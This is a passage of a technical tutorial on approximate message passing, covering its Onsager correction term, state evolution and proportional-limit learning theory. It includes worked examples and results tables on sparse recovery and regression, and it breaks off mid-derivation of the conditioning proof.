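# Approximate Message Passing, State Evolution and Gaussian Universality in High-Dimensional Learning

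## The learning problems these tools solve and the limit they work in

Approximate message passing (AMP) is a family of iterative algorithms that estimate many unknown quantities from many noisy, random measurements. State evolution, a short recursion on a few numbers, predicts AMP's accuracy at every step, and the prediction becomes exact as the problem grows. Most iterative methods come with only a guarantee that the error eventually falls below some bound. The original proofs of state evolution assume Gaussian data, and theorems on Gaussian universality establish when other data lead to the same answer. Together, these results let researchers calculate how well a learner, from linear regression up to a small neural network, will do with a given amount of data.

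A hidden rule with d unknown weights turns inputs into labels, and a learner sees n labelled examples. The underlying question is how accurately the learner can predict the label of a new input.

### Where classical theory stops

Linear regression is the simplest case. Each label is yᵢ = ⟨xᵢ, w⋆⟩ + εᵢ, where the vector w⋆ holds the d unknown weights, ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product and εᵢ is noise of variance σ². The inputs have independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d, which keeps ⟨xᵢ, w⋆⟩ of order one as d grows. The learner fits the weights by least squares. Its excess test error is the expected squared error on a new input minus the unavoidable noise variance σ².

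In classical theory, d is fixed and n grows. The sample covariance of the inputs then converges to the true covariance, and the excess error is σ²d/n, or σ²/α with α = n/d. This convergence fails when n and d are comparable. If the true covariance has equal eigenvalues and α = 2, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance spread from about 0.09 to 2.9 times the true value, and this spread persists as n and d grow in proportion. Least squares divides by these eigenvalues, so the small ones amplify the noise. With the true value scaled to 1, their reciprocals average α/(α−1) instead of 1, which makes the excess error σ²/(α−1). This is a limiting case of a formula that Bayati and Montanari derived in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* (2010) by following an AMP algorithm to convergence.

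The classical formula is off by a tenth with ten examples per weight (α = 10) and by a factor of two with two. At α = 1.1 it gives 0.91σ², while the true value is 10σ². Below α = 1, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly and the formula no longer applies. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), Hastie, Montanari and colleagues analysed the learner that picks the shortest of these vectors. They recovered the "double descent" of large neural networks, in which test error rises as the number of parameters approaches the number of samples and then falls again beyond it.

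Nonlinear models fail in less obvious ways. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated logistic regression with n = 4000 and d = 800, a ratio that is reasonably safe by the usual rule of thumb of five or ten samples per variable. The fitted coefficients were about 1.5 times too large. For variables with no effect, the true standard error was about 4.75, while the textbook formula gave 2.66, and p-values below 0.01 percent occurred about 14 times too often. Their replacement theory, which uses AMP in its proof, predicts these distortions from α and a single number measuring signal strength.

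That theory, like nearly everything that follows, works in the *proportional limit*, where n and d both grow to infinity while α = n/d stays fixed. The error does not shrink to zero in this limit, because the number of samples per unknown stays fixed. It does vary less and less from one data set to the next, so it converges to a definite function of α. For large α, σ²/(α−1) approaches the classical result σ²/α.

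### Teachers, students and the rules between them

Calculating an error requires specifying how the labels are generated. In the *teacher-student setting*, a teacher draws hidden weights and uses them to generate labels by a rule of known form. A student then receives the data and tries to recover the weights or match the teacher's predictions. In *Statistical physics of inference*, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015) separate the question of whether the data contain enough information from the question of whether an efficient algorithm can extract it. They acknowledge that this setting assumes a good model, while much of statistics is concerned with finding one.

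The standard rule is the *generalised linear model*, yᵢ = φ(⟨xᵢ, w⋆⟩, aᵢ), in which the label depends on the input through one linear projection and aᵢ supplies any randomness. Taking φ(z, a) = z + a gives linear regression, and taking φ = sign(z) gives the perceptron, a classifier with a flat boundary. Taking φ = |z| gives a real-valued version of phase retrieval, the problem of reconstructing a signal from intensities alone, which arises in X-ray crystallography. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) cover all of these cases with one theorem in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. The theorem assumes that the components of w⋆ are drawn independently from a known distribution.

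In a *multi-index model*, the label depends on k projections instead of one: y = g(⟨x, w⋆₁⟩, …, ⟨x, w⋆ₖ⟩), with k fixed as d grows. A two-layer neural network with k hidden units is an example, since each hidden unit computes one projection. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) notes that physicists call the model a committee machine when the label is a sum of separate functions of the projections. Deeper networks are also multi-index models if their first layer is narrow.

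The proportional limit is the natural scale for many of these rules, but not all. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent learns a broad class of multi-index models from about d samples, up to logarithmic factors. *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) shows that, for certain harder rules, a large class of efficient algorithms needs a number of samples that grows as a higher power of d, so these algorithms learn nothing useful at any fixed α.

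### The overlap

In the proportional limit the student's weights ŵ form a vector with a huge number of components, but the test error depends on very little of it. Draw a new input x, independent of the training data. The teacher's label depends on z = ⟨x, w⋆⟩ and the student's prediction on ẑ = ⟨x, ŵ⟩. Both are sums of d independent Gaussian terms, so they are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and three numbers describe them completely:

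- the variance of z, which is ρ = ‖w⋆‖²/d and belongs to the teacher;
- the variance of ẑ, which is ‖ŵ‖²/d;
- their covariance, q = ⟨ŵ, w⋆⟩/d, the *overlap*.

Any test error is then an integral over two Gaussian variables, whatever the value of d. In regression the excess error is ρ − 2q + ‖ŵ‖²/d. For the perceptron, student and teacher disagree on a fraction of inputs equal to the angle between their weight vectors divided by π. If the cosine of that angle is 0.9, the student gets 14 percent of new labels wrong. If the cosine is zero, it gets half of them wrong, which is no better than guessing.

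One number, the overlap q, is enough to describe the best possible student, who knows the teacher's rule and the distribution of its weights. That student estimates w⋆ by its average over the posterior, the distribution of weights given the data. The squared length ‖ŵ‖²/d of this estimate has the same expected value as the overlap, so the squared error per weight reduces to ρ − q. Barbier and colleagues proved that, for almost every α, q converges to the maximiser of an explicit function built from two one-dimensional estimation problems.

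The same q determines the smallest achievable squared error on a new label. The variable z is the sum of a part the student knows, √q V, and a part it does not, √(ρ−q) U, where U and V are independent standard Gaussians. Let g(V) be the average of φ(√q V + √(ρ−q) U, a) over U and a. The smallest error is then the average of φ(√ρ V, a)² minus the average of g(V)², which for linear regression equals ρ + σ² − q. Barbier and colleagues point out that plugging the estimated weights into φ does worse, because it ignores the student's remaining uncertainty.

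If the labels depend only on |z|, then w⋆ and −w⋆ produce identical data, so only the absolute value of the overlap is meaningful. In a multi-index model, the overlap becomes a k × k matrix with one entry for each pair of student and teacher projections.

### Three different errors

The question of how accurate a learner can be has three answers, and much confusion in this literature comes from mixing them up. The first is the *Bayes-optimal* error, which is the error of the posterior average, the estimator with the lowest possible mean squared error. The second is the error of *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which describes ordinary training, where we choose the weights that minimise the average training loss plus a regulariser. The third is the error of a particular algorithm after t steps, whether or not it has converged.

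Loureiro (2024), in *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning*, places the first two in a single family, in which the student postulates a prior and a likelihood. If these match the teacher's, the posterior average is Bayes-optimal. If the likelihood is instead the exponential of minus β times the training loss, and the prior is the exponential of minus β times the regulariser, the posterior concentrates on the ERM solution as β grows.

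Linear regression with Gaussian weights shows how much the three can differ. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 1, a student that always predicts zero has an excess error of 1. The recursion Bayati and Montanari derived for this case gives the following excess errors.

| α = n/d | Least squares (ERM, no regulariser) | Bayes-optimal | AMP, 1 step | AMP, 2 steps | AMP, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.591 | 0.645 | 0.599 | 0.592 |
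| 2 | 1 | 0.414 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.193 | 0.286 | 0.205 | 0.194 |

At two examples per weight, least squares does no better than predicting zero, while three steps of AMP come within one percent of the optimum. Regularisation closes the gap here, because least squares with a squared-length penalty of the right strength gives the posterior average. This equivalence is specific to Gaussian weights with Gaussian noise. For other teachers, ERM can fall short of the optimum under any such penalty, and so can every known fast algorithm. Barbier and colleagues map the values of α at which AMP's extension to generalised linear models reaches the Bayes-optimal error and the values at which it does not.

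### Two older methods

The replica method, a calculation from the statistical physics of disordered materials, gives the average over random data sets of the logarithm of Z, the constant that normalises the posterior. The overlap can be derived from the result. Averaging a logarithm is hard, but averaging Zˢ for a whole number s is manageable, because Zˢ describes s copies of the student, all trained on the same data. Averaging over the data couples these copies through their overlaps with one another. For large d a single configuration of overlaps dominates, and the usual assumption (replica symmetry) is that every pair of copies has the same overlap. The last step is to let s go to zero. According to Loureiro, swapping the order of the limits in d and s and extending a formula for whole numbers to values near zero both lack a general justification. The answers have nonetheless held up well.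 Physicists used the method to predict that a student learning from a perceptron with weights ±1 jumps abruptly to perfect learning at α ≈ 1.249, and Barbier and colleagues later proved the replica formula for generalised linear models as a class.

Belief propagation, by contrast, is an algorithm for finding the probability distribution of each variable in a graph whose edges record which variables interact. Every node repeatedly sends each neighbour a message summarising the messages it has received from its *other* neighbours. Leaving out the recipient's message prevents a node from counting its own information as new evidence, and the method is exact on a graph without loops. According to Montanari (2026), in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*, Robert Gallager introduced it in the 1960s for decoding error-correcting codes, and researchers on graphical models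 rediscovered it in the 1980s. Physicists had meanwhile developed a closely related technique, the cavity method, which analyses a system by removing one variable and calculating how the rest responds. They used it for pen-and-paper analysis and did not think of running it on a computer until the two lines of work met between 2000 and 2005.

In a regression problem every weight interacts with every example, so the graph connecting them is full of loops, and belief propagation would need n × d messages in each direction. AMP keeps belief propagation's update structure, but because each interaction is weak, it can replace the messages leaving a node with one number plus a correction. AMP doesn't borrow any procedure from the replica method, but the equations it satisfies at convergence are often the ones the replica method produces.

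### From spin glasses to AMP

The correction term in approximate message passing predates the algorithm. In 1977, David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer studied the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, in which many magnetic spins interact through random couplings. Their paper, *Solution of ‘solvable model of a spin glass’* (reprinted in a later collection as Anderson, Thouless and Palmer, 2005), led to the TAP equations, one for the average orientation of each spin. Each equation subtracts the part of the surrounding field that the spin itself has caused, which is called the Onsager term. The equations give the conditions a solution must satisfy but not a method for finding one.

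Decades later, engineers developed their own approximations. *Generalized Approximate Message Passing for Estimation with Random Linear Mixing* (Rangan, 2010) traces Gaussian approximations of belief propagation to work on separating the signals of users who share a radio channel. The name and modern form of AMP come from *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2009), which addressed recovering a signal with few nonzero entries from fewer measurements than unknowns. Linear programming did this well but slowly, while simple thresholding iterations were fast but needed more measurements. In simulations with signals of length 1000, adding one term derived from belief propagation let the thresholding iteration succeed at the same sparsity levels and measurement counts as linear programming. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari also derived state evolution heuristically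 and found that it described the iteration with the extra term but not the one without it.

The first rigorous proof of state evolution for Gaussian matrices used a technique from the study of spin glasses. Bolthausen (2012), in *An iterative construction of solutions of the TAP equations*, turned the TAP equations into an iteration in which the correction uses the estimate from one step earlier, and proved that it converges throughout the high-temperature region that physicists had predicted. Chen and Tang (2020), in *On convergence of the cavity and Bolthausen's TAP iterations*, describe AMP as a generalisation of this scheme. Bolthausen's technique tracks what each step reveals about the random matrix and treats the remainder as still random. It was circulating before the 2012 version, and Bayati and Montanari used it in their proof, which was posted in 2010 and published in 2011. Also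 in 2010, Rangan extended AMP to nonlinear and noisy outputs, and so to generalised linear models. He called his state evolution result a "Claim" because he had only sketched the argument.

Bayati and Montanari expected their theorem to hold well beyond Gaussian matrices. They called the question of which matrices it covers an outstanding open problem. Montanari's 2026 survey lists proofs for matrices with independent non-Gaussian entries, for rotationally invariant matrices (with a modified correction term), and for some matrices that are only partly random. The subject therefore combines an algorithm, a recursion that tracks it, and theorems that extend both to non-Gaussian data.

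## The approximate message passing iteration and its correction term

AMP differs by a single term from an older and simpler method called iterative thresholding. The setting is again linear regression, now in matrix form: y = Xw⋆ + ε, with the n inputs as the rows of X. The simple method starts from ŵ⁰ = 0 and repeats three operations:

- compute the residual, zᵗ = y − Xŵᵗ;
- multiply it by the transposed data matrix and add the result to the estimate, rᵗ = ŵᵗ + (1/α)Xᵀzᵗ;
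- denoise, ŵᵗ⁺¹ = ηₜ(rᵗ).

The denoiser ηₜ acts on each component separately. For a sparse signal it might set every small component to zero. The factor 1/α is there because each column of X has squared length close to α.

### Two steps of the simple iteration

In the first step the residual is y itself, so r⁰ = Xᵀy/α. Its j-th component is

r⁰ⱼ = w⋆ⱼ · (1/α)Σᵢxᵢⱼ² + (1/α)Σᵢxᵢⱼ(Σₗ≠ⱼ xᵢₗw⋆ₗ + εᵢ).

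The first term tends to w⋆ⱼ. The second is a sum of n terms with random signs, because neither w⋆ nor ε depends on X. By the central limit theorem, this sum is Gaussian with variance (ρ + σ²)/α. The denoiser's input is therefore the true weights plus Gaussian noise of known variance, and estimating the weights from such an input is a well-understood statistical problem.

After the second step the error looks much the same:

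r¹ⱼ − w⋆ⱼ ≈ (1/α)Σᵢxᵢⱼ(Σₗ≠ⱼ xᵢₗ(w⋆ₗ − ŵ¹ₗ) + εᵢ).

If we drew a new X and new labels at every step, the same argument would apply and the error would again be Gaussian. But we reuse the same data set, so ŵ¹ already depends on X and the central limit theorem no longer applies to the sum.

The size of the damage can be calculated from the prediction for a single example i, which is Σₗxᵢₗη₀(r⁰ₗ). Example i itself contributed xᵢₗyᵢ/α to r⁰ₗ. Let r̃ₗ be r⁰ₗ without that contribution. Since the contribution is small, a first-order expansion of η₀ gives

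Σₗxᵢₗη₀(r⁰ₗ) ≈ Σₗxᵢₗη₀(r̃ₗ) + yᵢ · (1/α)Σₗxᵢₗ²η₀′(r̃ₗ) ≈ Σₗxᵢₗη₀(r̃ₗ) + b₁yᵢ,

where b₁ = (1/n)Σₗη₀′(r⁰ₗ). Each of the d terms in the second sum is only of order 1/d, but they involve squares, so they do not cancel, and together they are of order one. The next term in the expansion involves cubes of xᵢₗ, which have random signs, and it vanishes as d grows. Schniter (2019), in *A Simple Derivation of AMP and its State Evolution via First-Order Cancellation*, carries out this calculation for a general step. His argument is heuristic because it treats r̃ₗ as fully independent of row i, when a weak dependence remains.

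So the prediction for each example contains a fraction b₁ of that example's own label. This makes the residual too small by b₁y, and multiplying by Xᵀ/α turns the shortfall into an error of −b₁r⁰ in the denoiser's input. The denoiser then receives (1 − b₁)w⋆ plus a mixture of the noise from both steps, instead of w⋆ plus noise. One step later, the error also contains ŵ¹, which is usually a nonlinear function of the earlier noise. When it is nonlinear, the error is not Gaussian even for a fixed true weight.

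With α = 2 and Gaussian weights and noise, both of variance 1, the best first denoiser halves its input, so b₁ = 1/4. The mean squared residual of the simple iteration is then 0.875, below the noise variance, although ŵ¹ has a mean squared error of 1.5 on new labels. Adding b₁y to the residual raises its mean square to 1.5. The corrected residual behaves like the error on an example the estimate has not seen.

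### The corrected iteration

AMP makes this repair at every step:

- zᵗ = y − Xŵᵗ + bₜzᵗ⁻¹, with bₜ = (1/n)Σⱼη′ₜ₋₁(rⱼᵗ⁻¹) and b₀ = 0;
- rᵗ = ŵᵗ + (1/α)Xᵀzᵗ;
- ŵᵗ⁺¹ = ηₜ(rᵗ).

The Onsager term is bₜzᵗ⁻¹, the previous corrected residual times a coefficient. The coefficient bₜ is the average derivative of the most recent denoiser over its d inputs, divided by α. The derivative appears because it measures how strongly an example's contribution to the input affects the estimate, so a denoiser that ignored its input would need no correction. Feng, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2021), in *A unifying tutorial on Approximate Message Passing*, trace the exact form of the coefficient to Stein's lemma, which equates the covariance between a Gaussian variable and a function of it to the variable's variance times the function's average derivative.

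The correction needs only one earlier residual, even though ŵᵗ depends on X through every previous step, because the earlier corrections have already accounted for the indirect dependence. If the denoiser also takes older iterates as inputs, the correction has one term for each iterate used, whose coefficient is the average derivative with respect to that iterate. Montanari gives this general form.

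Other algorithms also carry information over from the previous step. FISTA, an accelerated version of iterative soft thresholding, does so to converge faster, and *Onsager-corrected deep learning for sparse linear inverse problems* (2016) reports that it needs roughly ten times fewer iterations. The purpose of the Onsager term is instead to keep the denoiser's input in the form w⋆ plus Gaussian noise. Bayati and Montanari proved that it does so for Gaussian matrices. In Schniter's simulations at moderate size, with 3000 unknowns and 1500 measurements, the quantiles of the input error at iteration 5 lie very close to those of a Gaussian.

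### Symmetric matrices

Some problems supply a symmetric matrix of noisy pairwise measurements instead of inputs and labels. In low-rank estimation, the d × d observation is

Y = (λ/d)w⋆w⋆ᵀ + W,

where λ sets the signal strength, the weights have mean square 1, and W is a symmetric Gaussian matrix whose off-diagonal entries have variance 1/d. Montanari treats the detection of two communities in a network as a closely related problem, in which w⋆ⱼ = ±1 records the community of node j.

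The standard method is to compute the leading eigenvector of Y by multiplying a vector by Y again and again, rescaling each time. AMP inserts a denoiser and a correction:

ŵᵗ = ηₜ(uᵗ), uᵗ⁺¹ = Yŵᵗ − bₜŵᵗ⁻¹, bₜ = (1/d)Σⱼηₜ′(uⱼᵗ).

The correction here removes the influence of each component's estimate on itself. The estimate for component j enters the input of every other component l through Wₗⱼ and returns to j one step later through Wⱼₗ, which is the same number. The products Wⱼₗ² are all positive, so the d returning contributions add up to bₜŵⱼᵗ⁻¹. Thouless, Anderson and Palmer subtracted the same self-influence in their equations for magnetic spins. The sign differs from the regression case only because the regression term corrects a residual, which already has the prediction subtracted.

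After the correction, uᵗ behaves like μₜw⋆ + σₜg, where g is standard Gaussian noise and the numbers μₜ and σₜ can be calculated in advance. When the weights are ±1 with equal probability, the denoiser with the lowest mean squared error is tanh(μₜu/σₜ²). At λ = 1.7, an example that Feng and colleagues plot, a suitably scaled leading eigenvector has a mean squared error of 0.35 per weight, and AMP started from that eigenvector reduces it to about 0.18. The eigenvector method cannot use the fact that the weights are ±1, and for λ below 1 the leading eigenvector carries no information about w⋆.

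### Derivation from belief propagation

The calculation above checks an already known correction term. Donoho and colleagues explained how to derive it from belief propagation in a companion paper to their 2009 article. They wanted the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values that fits noiseless measurements exactly. Solving this problem, which linear programming can do, is the usual convex method for recovering sparse signals. To turn it into an inference problem, they defined a probability distribution over vectors w that satisfy y = Xw, with density proportional to exp(−β Σⱼ|wⱼ|). As β grows, the distribution concentrates on the solution.

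Each of the n × d messages that belief propagation sends in each direction is a whole probability distribution, which looks hopeless on a computer. The density of the graph linking weights to measurements is what makes it manageable. A message from a measurement to a weight combines the influence of d − 1 other weights, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian, and a mean and a variance describe it. The variances are nearly the same on every edge. For large β only the means need tracking:

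- from weight j to measurement i: ŵⱼ→ᵢ = η((1/α)Σₖ≠ᵢ xₖⱼzₖ→ⱼ);
- from measurement i to weight j: zᵢ→ⱼ = yᵢ − Σₗ≠ⱼ xᵢₗŵₗ→ᵢ.

In the large-β limit, η is the soft thresholding function, which moves its input towards zero by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is smaller than that amount.

The messages leaving any one node are almost identical, since each omits a single term out of many. Ignoring the differences altogether gives the simple thresholding iteration. Keeping them to first order gives AMP, and both of the extra terms in AMP appear at this point:

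1. The residual sent to weight j leaves out that weight's own contribution, so zᵢ→ⱼ ≈ zᵢ + xᵢⱼŵⱼ. Multiplying by xᵢⱼ/α and summing over i produces Xᵀz/α plus ŵⱼ, which is why AMP adds the current estimate back before denoising.
2. The estimate sent to measurement i leaves out that measurement's previous contribution, so ŵₗ→ᵢ ≈ ŵₗ − (1/α)xᵢₗzᵢη′(rₗ), with zᵢ and rₗ taken from the previous step. Multiplying by xᵢₗ, summing over l and subtracting from yᵢ produces the Onsager term.

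Donoho and colleagues stated that this argument justifies one step at a time, and left open whether small errors could in principle accumulate over several steps. Bayati and Montanari's proof avoided the question by analysing the AMP iteration directly, without reference to belief propagation. Schniter raises another objection, that the derivation requires only matrix entries of roughly equal size, which implies that AMP should work as well with structured matrices, such as those built from Fourier transforms, as with independent random entries. His own calculation shows that independence matters because, without it, the sums that should behave like Gaussian noise need not even stay of order one.

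### Choosing the denoiser

The input to each denoising step is the true weight plus Gaussian noise, so choosing ηₜ becomes a problem of estimating one number from a noisy observation. In large problems, the mean squared residual ‖zᵗ‖²/n divided by α accurately estimates the noise variance τₜ², so the variance doesn't have to be known beforehand.

If the distribution of the weights is known, the best choice is the posterior mean of each weight given its noisy observation. For Gaussian weights of variance ρ this is linear shrinkage, r/(1 + τₜ²/ρ), and for weights ±1 with equal probability it is tanh(r/τₜ²). For other distributions the posterior mean may have no closed formula, but it is a one-dimensional function and easy to approximate numerically. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

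Often one knows only that most weights are zero. The usual choice is then soft thresholding,

η(r; θ) = sign(r) · max(|r| − θ, 0),

with a threshold proportional to the noise level, θₜ = κτₜ. Its derivative is 1 for components that survive the threshold and 0 for the rest, so the Onsager coefficient is simply the number of nonzero components of ŵᵗ divided by n. The multiplier κ can be set for the worst case over all distributions with a given share of nonzero weights. Schniter uses κ = 1.14 when a tenth of the weights are nonzero. In his simulations the posterior mean had a lower error, as it should, since it uses the exact distribution of the weights.

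Soft thresholding loses little to other denoisers in the worst case. Donoho and colleagues compared denoisers by how many nonzero entries state evolution predicts AMP can recover per measurement, whatever the values of those entries. They proved that as α tends to zero, no other denoiser improves on the leading-order limit that soft thresholding achieves. When AMP with soft thresholding converges, it converges to a solution of the Lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on absolute values.

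### Cost per iteration

Each iteration multiplies once by X and once by Xᵀ, which takes about 2·n·d scalar multiplications for a general matrix. The Onsager term adds one average over d numbers and one scaled vector addition, which is negligible by comparison. It also requires storing the previous residual. When X consists of randomly chosen rows of a Fourier matrix, as in simplified models of magnetic resonance imaging, a fast transform reduces the work to order d log d operations, and the matrix need not be stored.

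The number of iterations does not grow with the problem size either. Donoho and colleagues increased d from 1024 to 262,144, with one measurement for every six unknowns and one nonzero entry for every eight measurements. The iteration count stayed nearly constant, and the mean squared error roughly halved every five iterations.

### The sparse-recovery experiments of 2009

The first evidence that the correction makes a practical difference came from experiments on noiseless sparse recovery, with m nonzero entries among d unknowns and n < d random linear measurements. The experiments tested how large m/n can be before recovery fails. Earlier work in combinatorial geometry had already shown that, in the limit of large d, linear programming almost certainly succeeds below a sharp boundary in m/n and almost certainly fails above it.

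Donoho and colleagues ran AMP for 1000 iterations on signals of length 1000, over a grid of values of α and m/n. They used 20 to 50 random problems at each point (the main text and the supplement give different counts) and took the boundary to be the value of m/n at which AMP solved half the problems. They tested three kinds of signal: sparse with either sign, sparse and nonnegative, and bounded between −1 and 1 with most entries equal to −1 or 1. In all three cases, the measured boundary matched that of linear programming within statistical error.

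A formula in the same paper puts the boundary for sparse signals with entries of either sign at m/n ≈ 0.19 when α = 0.1 and about 0.39 when α = 0.5. With 1000 unknowns, the boundary is at about 19 nonzero entries for 100 measurements and about 193 for 500.

To compare AMP directly with plain soft thresholding, Donoho and colleagues generated 200 problems at each grid point, again with d = 1000. AMP followed the predicted boundary closely, while plain thresholding failed at substantially smaller values of m/n. Poor tuning doesn't explain the gap, because Maleki and Donoho had already optimised the threshold and the form of the denoiser in an extensive study of plain thresholding, and even the best versions fell well short of linear programming.

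AMP matches linear programming in recovery, so its practical value depends largely on being faster. The timing tests compared AMP with LARS, which builds up the solution one variable at a time and was its closest rival in recovery performance. The measurements used randomly chosen rows of a Fourier matrix, and both algorithms stopped once the residual fell below 0.1 percent of the length of y. Times are in seconds of processor time, averaged over 20 problems.

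| Unknowns d | Measurements n | Nonzero entries m | AMP | LARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 820 | 80 | 1.32 | 1.51 |
| 32,768 | 1640 | 160 | 2.41 | 7.28 |
| 4096 | 1640 | 270 | 0.12 | 1.22 |
| 16,384 | 6560 | 1080 | 0.45 | 27.3 |

AMP's advantage over LARS is slight for very sparse signals and reaches a factor of 60 in the last row. With a dense matrix, the number of operations grows in proportion to m·n·d for LARS and to n·d per iteration for AMP.

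With 2000 unknowns, recovery success rates were also similar whether the nonzero entries were ±1, uniform, Gaussian or drawn from the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. Replacing the Gaussian matrix with random signs or random rows of a Fourier matrix left the boundary between successful and failed recovery in about the same place. However, these tests used noiseless, randomly generated signals, and Schniter reports that AMP often diverges when Fourier-type structured matrices are used to measure natural images.

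## State evolution, the scalar recursion that tracks the algorithm

State evolution gives the variance of the Gaussian noise in the denoiser's input at every step. In regression it starts at (ρ + σ²)/α, where ρ appears because the zero estimate misses every weight by its full value. Later estimates miss by less, and their mean squared error takes the place of ρ. The denoiser then determines the next error, which closes the loop:

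τ²ₜ₊₁ = (σ² + mse(t))/α, with mse(t) = E[(ηₜ(S + τₜZ) − S)²] and τ₀² = (σ² + ρ)/α.

Here S is a random variable with the distribution of the weights and Z is an independent standard Gaussian. The quantity mse(t) is the error per weight of the estimate ŵᵗ⁺¹, which the denoiser produces from an input with noise variance τₜ². The recursion uses only α, σ², the distribution of the weights and the denoisers, so one can compute the error at every step before drawing any data.

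### A linear example worked by hand

Suppose the weights are standard Gaussian, so ρ = 1, with α = 2 and σ² = 0.2. The best denoiser multiplies its input by 1/(1 + τₜ²) and leaves a mean squared error of τₜ²/(1 + τₜ²). The algorithm starts from the zero estimate, so τ₀² = (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6. The first denoising step leaves an error of 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, so τ₁² = (0.2 + 0.375)/2 = 0.2875.

| Step t | Noise variance τₜ² | Denoiser's multiplier | Error after denoising |
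|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.777 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.212 | 0.825 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.187 | 0.842 | 0.158 |
| 4 | 0.179 | 0.848 | 0.152 |
| limit | 0.174 | 0.852 | 0.148 |

At the limit the noise variance stops changing, so τ² = (0.2 + τ²/(1 + τ²))/2. Multiplying by 2(1 + τ²) and simplifying gives τ⁴ + 0.4τ² − 0.1 = 0. The positive root is τ² = −0.2 + √0.14 ≈ 0.174, and the error there is 0.174/1.174 ≈ 0.148. Near the limit, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1/(2(1 + τ²)²) ≈ 0.36, so three steps reduce it by a factor of about 20.

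Bayati and Montanari point out that, for Gaussian weights, their general formula matches the error of the optimal linear estimator. Researchers studying radio receivers had derived that error from the Marchenko–Pastur law, the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix. Conversely, the error as a function of σ² determines the eigenvalue distribution, so state evolution gives another derivation of the law.

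If the denoiser ηₜ instead returns its input unchanged, mse(t) = τₜ² and the recursion becomes τ²ₜ₊₁ = (σ² + τₜ²)/α. For α > 1, τₜ² converges to σ²/(α − 1), the error of ordinary least squares, which is 0.2 in this example. For α < 1, the noise grows without bound.

### The recursion and the limits of sparse recovery

State evolution also explains the sharp boundary in the sparse-recovery experiments. The measurements were noiseless (σ² = 0), so recovery succeeds if τₜ² shrinks to zero. Soft thresholding with threshold κτₜ gives a mean squared error of at most (1 + κ²)τₜ² on a nonzero weight. On a zero weight the mean squared error is 2[(1 + κ²)Φ(−κ) − κφ(κ)]τₜ², where Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of a standard Gaussian.

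If a tenth of the weights are nonzero and κ = 1.14, these errors are 2.30τₜ² and 0.11τₜ², and their weighted average is 0.329τₜ². So τ²ₜ₊₁ ≤ (0.329/α)τₜ², and the noise shrinks to zero geometrically whenever α exceeds 0.329. Below that value recovery fails, because the bound becomes an equality once τₜ is small compared with the nonzero weights, and the noise then grows.

This puts the boundary at 0.1/0.329 ≈ 0.30 nonzero entries per measurement. Donoho and colleagues derived their boundary from state evolution this way, choosing the best κ for each sparsity level. The calculation never uses the values of the nonzero weights, which is why Gaussian, uniform and Cauchy entries gave similar success rates.

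### The theorem and the meaning of convergence

Bayati and Montanari proved state evolution for a matrix X with independent Gaussian entries. The denoisers must be Lipschitz, meaning that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The weights need not be random, as long as their histogram converges to the distribution of S and their moments converge too. Then, for each fixed t, as n and d grow with n/d tending to α,

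(1/d) Σⱼ ψ(ŵⱼᵗ⁺¹, w⋆ⱼ) → E[ψ(ηₜ(S + τₜZ), S)]

with probability one. The test function ψ can be any function that satisfies |ψ(a) − ψ(b)| ≤ C(1 + ‖a‖ + ‖b‖)‖a − b‖ for some constant C, a condition that allows quadratic growth. Taking ψ to be the squared difference between the estimate and the truth gives the mean squared error, and taking the absolute difference gives the mean absolute error.

Convergence here concerns averages over all d coordinates, so a few coordinates can be far from their predicted values without affecting the result. Montanari notes that this convergence is equivalent to convergence of the histogram in Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square displacement that turns one distribution into the other. Bayati and Montanari show that the estimates of a few randomly chosen coordinates become independent in the limit, as if each came from a separate denoising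 problem.

By the same theorem, the noise terms at steps 0, 1, …, t are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances follow a recursion of the same kind. In regression, the covariance between steps s and t is σ² plus the average product of the two estimates' errors, all divided by α. In the worked example, the noise at steps 0 and 1 has covariance 0.2875 and correlation 0.69.

The theorem takes the dimension d to infinity with the number of steps t fixed, and only then can t grow. In the example, 0.148 is the limit taken in this order. The theorem therefore does not cover running AMP on a fixed data set until its iterates stop changing. This restriction is often mild in practice, because the recursion gets within any given distance of its limit in a number of steps that does not depend on d.

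### Why the Onsager term is exactly right

The heuristic calculation in Section 2 followed a single example's label through two steps. The proof uses Bolthausen's conditioning technique to control the dependence between the matrix and all earlier estimates. Bayati and Montanari explain the technique with the symmetric iteration from the low-rank problem, without the signal, so that the matrix is just the Gaussian W: uᵗ⁺¹ = Wŵᵗ − bₜŵᵗ⁻¹, with ŵᵗ = η(uᵗ). Two steps of this iteration are enough to show how the technique works.

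The starting vector ŵ⁰ is fixed, so u¹ = Wŵ⁰ is Gaussian, and its components have variance s² = ‖ŵ⁰‖²/d. The next step needs Wŵ¹, and ŵ¹ = η(u¹) depends on W. Computing the distribution of ŵ¹ given W would not help. The technique instead uses the distribution of W given u¹. All that u¹ reveals about W is the linear equation Wŵ⁰ = u¹, and a Gaussian matrix that satisfies known linear equations is a known part plus an independent Gaussian part. The rest is algebra:

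1. Split ŵ¹ into cŵ⁰ + v, where v is perpendicular to ŵ⁰. Then Wŵ¹ = cu¹ + Wv.
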